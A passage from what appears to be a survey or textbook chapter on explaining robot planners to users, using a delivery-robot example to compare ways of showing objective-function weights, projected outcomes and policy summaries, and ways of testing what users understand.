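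### Predicting the outcome or the planner's next choice

Chen and colleagues' third level is mainly about outcomes, such as how likely a plan is to succeed. Sanneman and Shah include predicted outcomes too, but they define their third level by what the system will do, or would do under other conditions. These predictions differ, since a user can know the projected outcomes of route B without knowing what the robot will do if B closes, which also depends on the weights.

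The claim that a display supports level 3 therefore does not specify which of the two it helps people predict. The National Academies' list of what makes a system predictable is more specific. It includes planned actions, their predicted consequences, the system's ability to cope with upcoming situations, and the uncertainty of its projections.

Sanneman and Shah's treatment of plans shows how hard it is to assign each piece of information a fixed level. They classify a plan as level 1 when a planner outputs it, but level 3 when an agent is carrying it out. Suppose the operator sees route B as a list of turns. Before approval, the operator reads the list to see what the planner has decided. Once the robot sets off, the operator reads the remaining turns on the same list to predict what the robot will do next.

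This distinction matters when the plan changes. Baier and colleagues describe the gap between deciding and acting as a core feature of many problems that involve a series of decisions, and note that an agent may change its plan before acting. If the robot meets an obstacle and turns back, the operator's screen accurately showed what the planner had decided but did not correctly predict what the robot would do.

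Policies are even harder to place. Suppose the robot's policy includes a rule to go around if the door on route B is closed. The rule is part of the planner's output, which is level 1, but it also describes what the robot would do in a particular circumstance, which is level 3. Sanneman and Shah list policies under level 2.

The frameworks also differ on where they place uncertainty. Chen and colleagues put the uncertainty of projections at level 3. The National Academies describe a model by Endsley and Jones that has uncertainty at all three levels and in the final decision. For the delivery robot, a faulty sensor could leave it unclear whether anything is in the corridor, which is uncertainty about data. The robot might detect an object but be unable to classify it as a box or a person, which is uncertainty about meaning. Whether the door will be open is uncertainty about the future, and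 whether route B will deliver the parcel as intended is uncertainty about the decision. The operator couldn't tell from a single confidence figure next to the route whether to check the sensor or the door.

### Explaining actions by beliefs and desires

Some researchers have built agents that explain their behavior in the terms people use to explain each other's. These agents follow the belief-desire-intention framework, which is also one of the sources of Chen and colleagues' model. Beliefs are what the agent has observed or takes to be true, desires are its goals, and intentions are the actions it has decided to take. If the delivery robot turned away from a closed door, it could explain this by its belief that the door is closed or by its desire to get the parcel to the office.

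Sanneman and Shah place explanations by belief at level 1 of their framework, because these report the agent's inputs, and explanations by desire at level 2. They place at level 3 the explanations some agents give for an action by naming the next one in the sequence, such as "the robot is turning back so that it can take the other corridor".

The placement of beliefs is questionable. If someone asks why the robot turned back, "the door is closed" is a good answer, and probably better than "the parcel has to reach the office", which was just as true before the robot turned. The robot's action depended on both, so it is odd to treat one as a fact and the other as a reason. Belief-desire-intention explanations also lack an obvious place for a planner's projections. The expected 14 minutes on route B would presumably count as a belief, as would the observation that the door is closed. But a user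 would check the two in different ways.

### The case for a common taxonomy

Baier and colleagues' 2026 overview divides the field into three broad areas by what is being explained: the sequence of decisions and the factors that led to it, the algorithm that made the decisions, and the environment as the agent represents it. The first area includes the agent's past and future actions and states, as well as its objectives. An explanation may also compare any of these with another sequence of decisions.

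Goals and projections both fit in this list, but in the same area. The planner's model, which produces the projections, falls under the environment, so a user who asks why the planner predicts 0.5 collisions on route A would start in one area and find the answer in another. Baier and colleagues put an agent's objectives with its decisions, but in discussing reinforcement learning they include rewards in the description of the environment. This follows the usual mathematical definition of the problem, in which rewards are part of the task given to the learner, but it could mislead a user into treating someone's choice of weights as a fact about the building.

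Baier and colleagues call for a unified taxonomy that covers planning, reinforcement learning and robotics, because researchers in each area tend to work on different parts of the problem. They don't offer their own list as a finished scheme. The basic terms need work too, and one line of research in Verhagen's (2026) dissertation on human-agent teams is to define transparency and explainability.

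### Working out what a user needs to know

A designer can't determine from any of these lists what to show a particular person. Sanneman and Shah recommend working this out with goal-directed task analysis, a method from human-factors research. The goals it analyzes are the person's, which may differ from the planner's. The analyst identifies the main goals of the person's job and divides them into smaller ones. For each smaller goal, the analyst lists the decisions the person has to make and what the person must perceive, comprehend and project to make each decision.

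The delivery robot's operator might have the goal of delivering parcels without accidents, which includes choosing safe routes. One decision is whether to approve route B. To decide, the operator needs to know which route the planner proposes and whether there are boxes in the corridor, understand whether the planner took the boxes into account, and predict the risk of a collision. For the person in the private room, who decides whether to hold the door, the analysis would produce a much shorter list, probably without the weights.

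For people who work together, Sanneman and Shah point to interdependence analysis, a method for working out what teammates need to observe and predict about one another. They suggest adding what teammates need to comprehend, so that the results cover all three levels. In their rover example, the engineer who monitors the vehicle's health and the scientist who monitors its science activities share some needs, such as knowing which science activities are planned. Each also has separate needs, and giving both of them all the information could overload them.

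### Testing what users know

The same analysis supplies questions for a test, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Experimenters freeze a simulation of the task at random moments, ask people about the situation and compare their answers with the truth. This measures what people know, which may be quite different from how well they feel they understand the system. The interruptions could disturb the task, but Endsley examined this in two studies in *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* and concluded that the questions were not intrusive. Experimenters have since used similar questions to test displays based on Chen and colleagues' model.

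Sanneman and Shah give three sample questions for the rover's engineer: what the current battery level is (level 1), how much power the rover needs to reach the next location (level 2), and whether it has enough to get there and do its scientific work (level 3). But the level 2 answer is itself a prediction, because the trip hasn't happened yet. The engineer could therefore get it wrong because of a mistaken forecast, even with a perfect understanding of the rover's goals and constraints.

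Asking users about a planner's goals and projections separately would be more informative. An experimenter could ask for the most extra time the delivery robot will take to avoid one expected collision, and read the correct answer, 20 minutes, from the objective function. The experimenter could also ask which route the robot will take if B closes, and check the answer by running the planner again.

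Questions about outcomes need more care because an answer can be checked against either the planner's prediction or the true outcome. Suppose the planner's model doesn't include the boxes on route B, so it predicts 0.1 collisions there when the true figure is 0.5. A user who answers 0.1 has understood the display but has a false belief about route B. A user who answers 0.5 may have ignored the display or noticed that it was wrong. To tell these users apart, the experimenter has to ask both what the planner predicts and what the user expects to happen.

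## Showing users the objective function

The delivery robot's objective function fits on one line: a penalty of 1 per minute, 20 per expected collision and 2 per private room. Many objective functions are far longer, and some exist only as a neural network that returns a score. Designers can describe such a function to users, in full or in shortened form. They can also show how the robot behaves in well-chosen situations and let users infer the weights.

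### Listing every weight

Researchers who study reward functions call each weighted quantity a feature, so the robot's three features are minutes, collisions and private rooms. The most direct way to describe the function is to list every feature with its weight.

Users may misread the list as a ranking of what matters most. The size of a weight depends on the unit. If the designer measures time in hours instead of minutes, its weight goes from 1 to 60, well above the collision weight, but the robot behaves the same. Even with the units fixed, a small weight can have a large effect. Time has the smallest weight but changes the total most across the three routes. It varies by 10 minutes, which changes the total by 10. Expected collisions vary by 0.4, which changes the total by 8, and private rooms change it by 4.

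Exchange rates avoid the problem with units. "The robot will spend up to 20 extra minutes to avoid one expected collision, and up to 2 to stay out of a private room" is true whether the program measures time in seconds or hours. But a function with twenty features needs nineteen rates, and to compare two features other than time, a user has to divide one rate by another.

People without technical training can apply a table of weights, at least in small tasks. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested 15 people, who read descriptions of what a robot was supposed to achieve and picked the matching video out of three. Some descriptions were goals, stated as facts to bring about. Others were tables of scores, such as 50 points for ending the task while holding a suitcase. Participants chose correctly 93 per cent of the time with goals and 91 per cent with scores. The differences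 in accuracy, time and reported effort were not statistically significant, although 87 per cent of participants found goals easier. A study this small could miss a moderate difference, and its tasks involved no chance, so Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

Another 15 people did the reverse and wrote down objectives for behaviour they had watched. Only 18 per cent of their goals were correct, compared with 47 per cent of their score tables. The most common mistake was to list things that were true partway through, such as the robot holding the suitcase, which it later put down. In a follow-up with five people, the videos highlighted facts that stopped being true, and the figures rose to 73 per cent for goals and 67 per cent for score tables. Users reading a goal condition might make the same mistake and take it for a list of things the robot will do on the way. A display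 could reduce the risk by labelling the goal condition "true at the end".

### Leaving features out or merging them

A designer can shorten a long list by showing only some of the features. Suppose the robot's screen leaves out private rooms. The two remaining weights give totals of 20, 16 and 22 for routes A, B and C, so the user correctly expects the robot to take B. If B then closes, the user will expect A, but the robot will take C. A subset that explains the current choice can therefore lead the user to predict the next one wrongly. With a note that the list is incomplete, the user would at least know to be careful.

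The other way to shorten the list is to merge features into broader ones, which researchers call abstraction. A robot in a real building might have separate weights for bumping into chairs, carts and walls, and others for entering offices, meeting rooms and quiet areas. The screen could show these as just "collisions" and "disturbing people". Users lose little information if the weights within each group are similar.

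Merging features with very different weights is worse than showing too few. If the screen combined collisions and private rooms as "incidents" and gave them their average weight of 11, the totals would be 37.5, 26.1 and 21.1. The user would expect the planner to choose route C, even though the screen shows every feature in some form.

### Showing the best and worst plans

Users can also learn about the weights from examples. The simplest display shows the plans that score best and worst. As the earlier inequalities showed, a user who knows the other two weights and sees the robot choose B can infer that the collision weight is at least 5. If the screen also labels A as the worst route, A must have a higher total than C, which requires a collision weight above 15. Neither label gives an upper bound on the collision weight.

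This works because all three routes are sensible. In a full-sized task, the worst plan is likely to be absurd, such as driving in circles through private rooms and hitting every obstacle. Almost any set of weights would rank that plan last, so it gives users almost no information. Users learn much more from a contrast with a plan that somebody might reasonably have preferred.

### Choosing informative demonstrations

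*Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) looks for the situations in which a robot's behaviour reveals most about the weights in its objective function. The robot is a simulated self-driving car that trades safety against efficiency. A passenger learns a good deal about that trade-off when the car speeds up to cut in front of another car, but nothing when it changes into an empty lane, because a cautious car and an aggressive one would both do that.

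To choose such examples, the program needs a model of how people learn from them. Huang and colleagues represent the user's beliefs as probabilities over possible sets of weights, $\theta$. After the user has seen the robot's behaviour $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_n$ in $n$ situations, the probabilities are

$$P(\theta \mid \xi_1, \dots, \xi_n) \propto P(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\xi_i \mid \theta)$$

$P(\theta)$ is what the user believed beforehand, and $P(\xi_i \mid \theta)$ is how likely the user thinks that behaviour would be if the weights were $\theta$. The program adds one situation at a time, choosing the one that most raises the probability of the true weights. It stops after ten situations, or earlier if no other situation would raise that probability.

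A user who reasons exactly would reject every set of weights under which the observed behaviour isn't optimal. For example, if a user considers five sets of weights equally likely and then sees the delivery robot take route B, they would reject any of the five under which route B isn't optimal.

| Weights (minute, collision, room) | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | B's excess over the best | Probability after seeing B, approximate reasoning |
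|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 0.5 | 12 | 14.7 | 20.2 | 2.7 | 0.02 |
| 1, 4, 2 | 16 | 16.4 | 20.4 | 0.4 | 0.23 |
| 1, 2, 8 | 27 | 22.2 | 20.2 | 2 | 0.05 |
| 1, 20, 2 | 24 | 18 | 22 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 1, 100, 2 | 64 | 26 | 30 | 0 | 0.35 |

By exact reasoning, one demonstration eliminates the first three rows, and the last two each have a probability of one half. But in the second row B misses being the best route by only 0.4, and few people could tell. Huang and colleagues therefore also model approximate reasoning. In one version, the user rejects a set of weights only if the observed plan falls short by more than some threshold. In another, the user never rejects any weights completely, but considers them less likely the further the plan falls short:

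$$P(\xi \mid \theta) \propto e^{-\lambda d}$$

Here $d$ is the shortfall and $\lambda$ says how sharply the user discriminates. The last column of the table uses $\lambda = 1$.

The next demonstration should distinguish a collision weight of 20 from one of 100. It could offer the robot a direct corridor that takes 10 minutes with 0.5 expected collisions and a detour that takes 30 minutes with 0.1, neither of which crosses a private room. With a weight of 20, the totals are 20 for the corridor and 32 for the detour, so the robot takes the corridor. With a weight of 100, they are 60 and 40, so it takes the detour. Closing route B wouldn't distinguish the weights, because the robot takes C with either one.

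An exact reasoner would know the weights after seeing the robot go straight ahead. The approximate reasoner would give the true weights a probability of only 0.53, and the weights in the second row would still have 0.36. A program that assumes exact reasoning would stop here and leave the approximate reasoner unsure.

Huang and colleagues tried three measures of how close two behaviours are. The first is the shortfall in the score. The second is the physical distance between two paths, since people may confuse paths that look alike. The third treats all paths with the same strategy as identical, so every merge in front of the other car counts as one kind of behaviour. Combining these measures with the two versions of approximate reasoning gave six models of the user. They used each model to choose examples and then tested how well people could anticipate the car in new situations. One approximate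 model did significantly better than exact reasoning, and the others did about as well. That supports the general idea, but most of the plausible guesses about how people learn brought no improvement.

People did better when the examples covered all the strategies the car might use, so the examples for a car that sometimes cuts in must also include one where it brakes and merges behind. The best results came from combining an approximate model with a requirement to cover every strategy. Users of the delivery robot should therefore see it both accept a detour and refuse one.

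The method assumes that users already know which features count. Suppose the robot's weights were 1, 2 and 8, so that it took route C, and the user did not know that private rooms mattered. Route C takes six minutes longer than B and has the same number of expected collisions. No positive weights on time and collisions can explain the choice, so the user would probably conclude that the robot had made a mistake. A list of features, even without weights, would have prevented this. The inference also fails if users copy what they saw in the most similar situation without thinking about weights.

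*Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*, a 2024 thesis from Carnegie Mellon University, also teaches people reward functions through examples. It is intended for engineers, passengers and nearby drivers. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) applies a related idea to verbal descriptions of plans. When an operator asks a warehouse robot what it is doing, the robot names the most informative steps of its plan first. After hearing a fifth of the plan, about two actions, participants predicted correctly 85 per cent of the time. This may help an operator identify the robot's task, but two actions are unlikely to reveal how it weighs delay against collisions.

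### Measuring what users have understood

To compare these methods, experimenters need a way to score understanding. Sanneman and Shah suggest four kinds of test. A free-response question asks the user to describe in their own words what the robot is trying to achieve, and the experimenter counts how many of the true features the answer mentions. A feature-selection question offers a list and asks which features are in the objective function. If $F$ is the set of true features and $F_H$ the set the user picks, a natural score for either test is

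$$\frac{|F_H \cap F|}{|F_H \cup F|}$$

A user who picks minutes, collisions and battery use gets two of the robot's three features right and adds one wrong one, and so scores 2 out of 4, or 0.5. The free-response version is harder because the user has to think of the features unprompted. Graders may also disagree about whether "it tries to be polite" refers to private rooms.

In a preference question, the user sees two plans and picks the one the robot would rank higher. A user who gets $m$ of $n$ pairs right scores $m/n$. For the delivery robot, A and C make a good pair, because the user has to know that collisions and private rooms together outweigh ten minutes. These questions test the whole ranking of plans, so they can expose errors that a question about the best plan would miss.

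The fourth test asks the user to demonstrate the best plan. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, score it by regret, the reward lost by following the user's plan instead of the best one:

$$BD = 1 - \frac{R(\xi^*) - R(\xi^H)}{R(\xi^*) - R(\xi^-)}$$

$R$ is the true reward, $\xi^*$ the best plan, $\xi^H$ the user's plan and $\xi^-$ the worst plan. Since the robot minimises costs, each route's reward is its total cost with a minus sign. A user who picks route C loses 4 out of a possible 6 and scores 0.33. A user who picks B scores 1, but so would a user who believed the collision weight was 600 and a third of users who guessed at random.

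Sanneman and colleagues also use a test called feature ranking. The user ranks the features by weight, and the experimenter turns the ranking into a set of pairs such as "collisions above rooms". With $W_{GT}$ for the true pairs and $W_H$ for the user's, the score is

$$FR = \frac{|W_H \cap W_{GT}|}{|W_H \cup W_{GT}|}$$

A user who ranks time above private rooms but gets the other two pairs right scores 2 out of 4. But if this user is thinking in quarter-hours, each with a weight of 15, the whole ranking is correct. The test is fair only when the features share a unit or the question states the units.

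Knowing the weights and knowing what behaviour they lead to seem to be partly separate skills. In her doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023), Sanneman ran an experiment with four measures and analysed which scores rose and fell together. She found two components, one reflecting how closely the person's features and weights match the robot's, and the other how closely the resulting behaviour matches. An experiment that measures only one of these could rank the explanation methods in the wrong order for users who need the other.

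### Comparing the methods

In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), Sanneman and Shah compared a broad range of these methods in experiments with people. They varied the number of features in the reward function and measured understanding and mental workload, which is how much of a person's mental capacity a task uses.

As the number of features increased, workload rose and understanding worsened. Giving people the reward information directly worked well for both simple and complex reward functions, but showing all or nearly all of it was associated with higher workload. Of the other methods, abstractions supported understanding best. For complex reward functions, they were also associated with lower workload and better ratings from participants.

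The result favours descriptions over demonstrations, which makes sense when the weights are already written down. A person who reads "20 per collision" doesn't have to infer that weight from watching the planner take a detour. Demonstrations remain useful for bystanders, who may never see a list of weights, and for features that are hard to put into words.

Sanneman's thesis extends the experiments to people doing several tasks at once and to teams of robots. The trade-off between complete information and workload appeared there too. Abstractions were again promising, but the right ones depended on the domain, the situation and the user. Participants rated scenarios with more robots more favourably, and Sanneman suggests that several robots with simple, separate plans may be easier to interpret than a few robots with complicated ones.

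### Trading detail against workload

Designers usually group features by hand, and the "incidents" example shows how badly this can work. Sanneman and colleagues tested a way to group them automatically. In their main task, each square of a five-by-five grid had a reward between −1 and 1, and participants had to find the path from start to goal with the highest total reward. Participants saw a heat map that divided the grid into one to eight regions, each shown in a single colour, rather than the 25 individual rewards.

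Two numbers describe such a map. Complexity is the amount of information that a region gives about which square is meant. It is zero if the whole grid is one region, and 3 bits if there are eight equally likely regions. Distortion is the average squared error that remains when someone predicts rewards from the map as well as possible:

$$D(Z;Y) = \frac{1}{|Y|} \sum_{(X,Y)} \left( \hat{Y}(Z(X)) - Y \right)^2$$

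$X$ is a square, $Y$ is its reward, $Z(X)$ is the region it belongs to, and $\hat{Y}$ is the best prediction of the reward for that region. If two squares worth 0.2 and 0.6 share a region, the best prediction is 0.4 and the distortion is 0.04. If the squares are worth −0.8 and 0.8, the best prediction is 0 and the distortion is 0.64. Both maps are equally simple, but people using the second would go to the wrong squares.

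The information bottleneck is a method for finding regions that retain as much information about the reward as possible for a given amount of detail. It maximises

$$I(Y;Z) - \beta \, I(X;Z)$$

where $I(Y;Z)$ is the information that the regions carry about the reward, $I(X;Z)$ is the complexity, and $\beta$ is the price of each bit of detail. A higher $\beta$ produces fewer, larger regions. Used alone, the method would have made distortion fall whenever complexity rose, and the experimenters wanted to vary them separately. They therefore made some maps for the wrong reward function, such as vertical strips based only on a square's column.

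In the first task, rewards either fell gradually with distance from one square or were placed at random. In the second, the reward for collecting a sample varied with the amount of blue in its colour, either continuously or in steps. Each task had 45 participants after exclusions, and each participant saw two maps. The NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire, measured workload. The table gives rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1.

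| Reward function | Distortion and feature ranking | Distortion and best demonstration | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, gradual | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Grid, random | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Colours, continuous | −0.47 | Not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colours, in steps | −0.40 | Not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

When Sanneman and colleagues combined the two reward functions in each task and allowed for differences between people, workload did rise significantly with complexity in both tasks. The link between distortion and the best-demonstration score remained non-significant for colours.

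The very strong correlation with feature ranking is less impressive than it looks, because some loss of accuracy is inevitable when people can't tell from the map which of two squares of the same colour is worth more. The best-demonstration scores are a better measure of whether people could use what they saw, and the results were mixed. In the grid task, the heat map covered the squares that participants had to cross, but in the colour task they had to read the map, match it to the samples and then plan a path. Sanneman and colleagues suspect that the extra matching step weakened the result, as did lucky guesses by people whose maps contained no useful information.

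To use the method, a designer could decide how much workload users can bear, find the matching level of complexity and choose the map with the least distortion at that level. This requires the true reward function, and the exact calculation becomes slow in large tasks. The maps also show the reward of each place or colour, whereas the delivery robot's weights describe trade-offs between different kinds of cost. Grouping squares and grouping kinds of cost may not be equally easy to follow.

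### Reward functions that a program learned

A list of weights is available only if somebody wrote one. A program can instead learn its reward function from demonstrations or from people's choices between pairs of behaviours. The result is often a neural network that returns a number for each step and has no features that a designer could name on a screen.

In 2022, Jenner and Gleave proposed simplifying such a function before displaying it. Adding a potential to a reward function changes the numbers without changing how it ranks policies. Their program searches the potentials it can represent for the one that makes the rewards easiest to read. It needs only the network's outputs, so it doesn't matter how the network works inside.

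"Easiest to read" has to become something a program can measure, and Jenner and Gleave offer two measures. One favours sparse rewards, which are close to zero at most steps, so that the user can concentrate on the few that count. The other favours smooth rewards, which change little from one step to the next, so that the user can follow a trend:

$$J_{\text{sparse}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|r_t|\,\big], \qquad J_{\text{smooth}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|r_t - r_{t+1}|\,\big]$$

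$r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the displayed steps. Jenner and Gleave recommend showing users several simplified versions, because a function can be easy to understand for different reasons.

The method worked well when there was a simple function to find. In a ten-by-ten grid with a reward of 1 at a single goal square, adding a random potential made the display unreadable, and the method recovered something close to the original. Learned functions were much harder to simplify. In the same grid, a function learned from preferences was still noisy after simplification, and one learned from demonstrations was even further from the true reward. On a standard control problem with a car on a hill, the simplified functions were noticeably clearer but kept some noise.

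That noise may be useful. On the car problem, the program cleaned up disguised versions of the true reward, so Jenner and Gleave conclude that the noise it couldn't remove from the learned function was probably real error. A display that stays noisy would then be a reason to distrust the function. They assessed their results by inspecting plots, and the training feedback was synthetic, so the work doesn't show that users can spot a misplaced reward in such a display. The display also gives users a number for every step without explaining it. A low number outside the lecture hall might reflect noise, crowds or a quirk of the training data.

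Fitting a second, simpler model with named features would give users reasons, but Jenner and Gleave point out that such a model usually isn't equivalent to the original. The explanation would then describe a slightly different objective.

Counterfactual trajectory explanations, which date from 2024, show a stretch of behaviour next to an altered version of it, with the learned reward for each. Suppose the robot's learned function gives 7 for driving past the lecture hall and 3 for going around it. A user who expected the opposite has found a possible fault without reading any weights. But the detour is also longer, so the user can't tell from one pair whether the function penalises the delay or rewards passing the hall. A second pair, with a detour of the same length somewhere else, would help. Nobody had tested the method on people when it first appeared.

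### Requests to a language model

People increasingly give a language model a task in ordinary words and receive a plan. If someone types "take this parcel to the far office quickly, but try not to disturb anyone", repeating the request on the screen wouldn't show them how the model weighed speed against disturbance.

Rani and colleagues observe that a language model has to translate such a request into an underlying objective, and that the request may not contain enough information for this. They call an objective underspecified for a given behaviour if other behaviours would satisfy it equally well. "Take this parcel to the far office" is underspecified because all three routes deliver the parcel. Adding "try not to disturb anyone" still doesn't determine the route, since the planner would choose C if the phrase were read as a strict rule against private rooms, but B if it were read as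 a weight of 2 per room.

If the language model writes its interpretation as a goal condition and weights, and a conventional planner then finds the plan, the interface can show them to the user. The user can see "2 minutes per private room", object that the rooms are full of people taking exams, and change the number before the robot leaves. All the methods for describing weights apply here. This translation is probably the most useful thing to show, because it contains the decisions the user didn't make.

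If a language model returns a route directly, there may be no objective function weights to display. Developers use reward functions to tune language models on human feedback, as Sanneman and colleagues mention, but those functions score the model's responses during training and don't set a penalty for a collision in this building. If asked for its priorities, the model produces more text, which may not match how it chooses a route.

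A designer can check whether the displayed weight matches the model's behaviour by giving the model the same choice repeatedly, varying the length of the detour and the wording, and noting where it switches routes. If it takes detours of up to 20 minutes to avoid one expected collision, however the choice is worded, "20 minutes per collision" is a fair description of its behaviour. If it takes a 25-minute detour under one wording and rejects a 5-minute one under another, it has no stable weight to display.

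## Showing users the projected outcomes

A user who knows that the delivery robot will spend up to 20 extra minutes to avoid a collision still doesn't know when the parcel will arrive. They also need the projection for the route the robot has chosen.

### Computing a projection

If the outcome of every action is certain, a program applies the actions' effects one after another, as in the example with the truck and the car. It saves the state after every step, so it can report where the robot will be in five minutes as well as when the robot will arrive.

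The formula for $J_i$ accounts for a policy's branches. It gave 14 minutes for route B, where the door is open three times out of four. Because the formula produces a value for every state along the way, the screen can change the total from 14 minutes to 17 as soon as the robot finds the door closed.

Some policies can return to the same state. Suppose a robot waits one minute for a lift, gets in with probability one half, and otherwise waits again. The expected wait in minutes, $J$, appears on both sides of the equation $J = 1 + 0.5J$, so $J$ is 2. A larger task gives one such equation for each state, and the program solves them together.

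A program can also work forwards, using expected counts like those in Yau and colleagues' table. If $x_{sa}$ is the number of times it expects the robot to take action $a$ in state $s$, the projection is

$$J_i = \sum_{s,a} x_{sa} \, QA_i(s,a)$$

At the lift, the robot's expected number of waits is two, at one minute each, which again gives 2. Sukkerd and colleagues use these counts when searching for alternative plans. The counts are also useful for display because they give the projection for any attribute, even one with no weight, such as noise outside a lecture hall.

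If the model is too large for either calculation, or exists only as a simulator, the program can run the policy many times and average the results, but the average varies from one batch of runs to the next. With a 10 per cent chance of one collision per trip, 100 runs give a standard error of 0.03, so the screen could easily show 0.07 today and 0.13 tomorrow with no change in the building. With 10,000 runs, the standard error falls to 0.003.

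### Displaying a plan

The simplest display is a list of actions. It works for a dozen steps, but Baier and colleagues point out that conveying a plan with hundreds or thousands of steps is hard even when no outcomes are random. The order of the list also matters. In the warehouse experiment from *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, people guessed the robot's goal well after hearing a fifth of the plan in the paper's ordering, but to do as well they needed about half of the plan in one simpler ordering and almost all of it in another. Someone who has to act during the plan, such as by holding a door open, instead needs the steps in the order they will happen, preferably on a timeline with the minutes marked.

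Sukkerd and colleagues draw the plan on a map of the building, along with the factors that determine its projected values, such as obstacle density and which areas are private. A user can then see where on the route the 0.1 expected collisions come from, and may notice that the map is missing some boxes. A row of figures for minutes, collisions and rooms makes routes easier to compare but doesn't show locations. It therefore makes sense to show both.

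Animation adds speed and timing, but it can show only one course of events. An animation of route B must show the door either open or closed, and a user who sees it open will expect a 13-minute trip. Augmented reality, which overlays graphics on a view of the real surroundings, could draw the robot's path on the floor in front of it. This would probably suit bystanders best, since they wouldn't have to match a map to the corridor. Baier and colleagues note that roboticists have tried augmented reality for explanations, and also suggest it for planners without a physical body.

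### Turning the numbers into words

Sukkerd and colleagues generate sentences from templates. The designer specifies each attribute's kind and supplies the everyday words for it, and the program fills in the numbers. Each of the three kinds of attribute has its own rule.

| Kind of attribute | What to state | Sentence for route B |
|---|---|---|
| Count of events | The expected number | The expected number of collisions is 0.1. |
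| Standard measurement | The expected amount, with its unit | The expected travel time is 14 minutes. |
| Invented scale | How often each degree is expected to occur | The robot is expected to be non-intrusive at 5 locations, somewhat intrusive at 2 and very intrusive at 1. |

The last sentence requires more detail about the building. Suppose every trip along B passes through five public places and one private room. It also crosses one semi-private area if the door is open, or five if the robot has to go around. The expected number of semi-private areas is then $0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 5 = 2$.

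A single score for intrusiveness would be shorter, but it would depend on the designer's weights and could hide differences between routes. If a semi-private area is 1 point and a private room is 3, route B has an expected total of 5 points. A route through five semi-private areas and no private rooms also has 5, although the people in the building might feel very differently about the two. If the designer raises a private room to 4 points, B's total rises to 6 even though the trip is the same. Minutes and counts of places don't have this problem, because users can check them with a watch or by following the robot.

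Splitting the scale into counts doesn't remove the averaging. A real trip along B crosses either one semi-private area or five, never two.

### What an expected value leaves out

An expected 0.1 collisions could mean a 10 per cent chance of one collision or, if the robot occasionally hits a whole row of chairs, a 1 per cent chance of ten. The planner adds 2 to the total in both cases, because its weight is 20 per expected collision, but a user may find the second much worse. If no trip can have more than one collision, "about one trip in ten" is clearer than "0.1 expected collisions", which some people might take to mean a minor collision.

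The chance of a collision can be low for one trip but high over a month of deliveries. If trips are independent and each has a 10 per cent chance of a collision, the chance of at least one collision in ten trips is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65 per cent.

For travel time, a range shows the user that the trip will take 13 or 17 minutes. If the parcel has to arrive within 15 minutes, the robot will be late whenever the door is closed, so its probability of success is only 75 per cent, even though the expected time is 14 minutes. A route that always took exactly 15 minutes would have a worse expected time but would never be late. The planner would still choose route B if the routes were otherwise equal, because its objective function contains no deadline. Showing the probability of success can therefore reveal that something is missing from the planner's goals.

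The worst case on route B is 17 minutes, which is useful to someone who has to plan around the delivery. Other tasks have no worst case, such as waiting for the lift, which could in theory take forever. It would be better to tell users that the robot gets in within five minutes on about 97 per cent of trips. For collisions, the worst case is nearly useless because a collision is possible on all three routes.

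All of these figures assume that the model's probabilities are right. If nobody has measured how often the door is open, and the true probability could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, the expected time could be anywhere from 15 minutes down to 13.4. Counting how often the door is open would narrow that range, but it wouldn't change the range from 13 to 17 minutes, which reflects how much trips differ. A display that says only "13 to 17 minutes" leaves out the uncertainty about the door's probability.

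### Summarising a policy

A full policy covers every state the robot might reach, which is far too many to show. Policy summaries show what it does in a few of them. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, pick the states where the choice of action makes the most difference:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the expected total reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. The delivery robot's rewards are its costs with a minus sign. Where the three routes divide, the values are −24, −18 and −22, so the importance is −18 − (−24) = 6. In a lobby where the robot can pass a pillar on either side at the same cost, the importance is 0.

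The algorithm runs simulations and keeps the most important moments, each with some of the steps before and after it for context. Amir and Amir used it to make summaries from 50 simulated games of Pacman, each consisting of five 40-step clips. Participants watched summaries of programs that differed in skill and chose one to play on their behalf. They were significantly more likely to choose the better player after watching these summaries than after watching random clips or the first clips from a game. A variant that avoids including several similar moments improved their choices further.

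The measure has an obvious weakness. One terrible option is enough to make a state important, so if the robot could drive down a staircase, every moment near the stairs would qualify. Amir and Amir themselves note that the measure is sensitive to how many actions are available. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, subtract the average value instead of the lowest:

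$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q(s,a)$$

A state is critical if this gap exceeds a threshold. The gap is about 3.3 where the three routes divide. The staircase would still raise the gap, but by much less when there are many other actions to average over.

Both measures rely on the program's own estimates, so the summary will omit a dangerous situation if those estimates don't mark it as dangerous. Huang and colleagues want users to look for such gaps. For example, a passenger should worry if a self-driving car's critical states don't include red lights. They tested this with 72 people and the game Pong, using sets of critical states they had built by hand. Seeing a wrong action significantly lowered people's trust, but leaving out a critical state or including one that wasn't critical did not. Almost half of the people who had seen only correct behaviour still chose to take over in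 critical situations like the ones the program had just handled well.

That is a poor result for users who have to notice what is missing, although each of the six groups had only about a dozen people. In a second experiment, described in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), participants saw critical states from two Pong policies, one with far more training, and said whether they trusted each and when they would take control. Huang and colleagues conclude that critical states led to more appropriate trust than watching the program play.

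Summaries also work poorly for comparing two programs. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that programs of very different ability may behave alike in their most important states, and proposes summarising the states where they choose different actions. For example, two delivery robots might both choose B at the start and differ only in what they do at a closed door.

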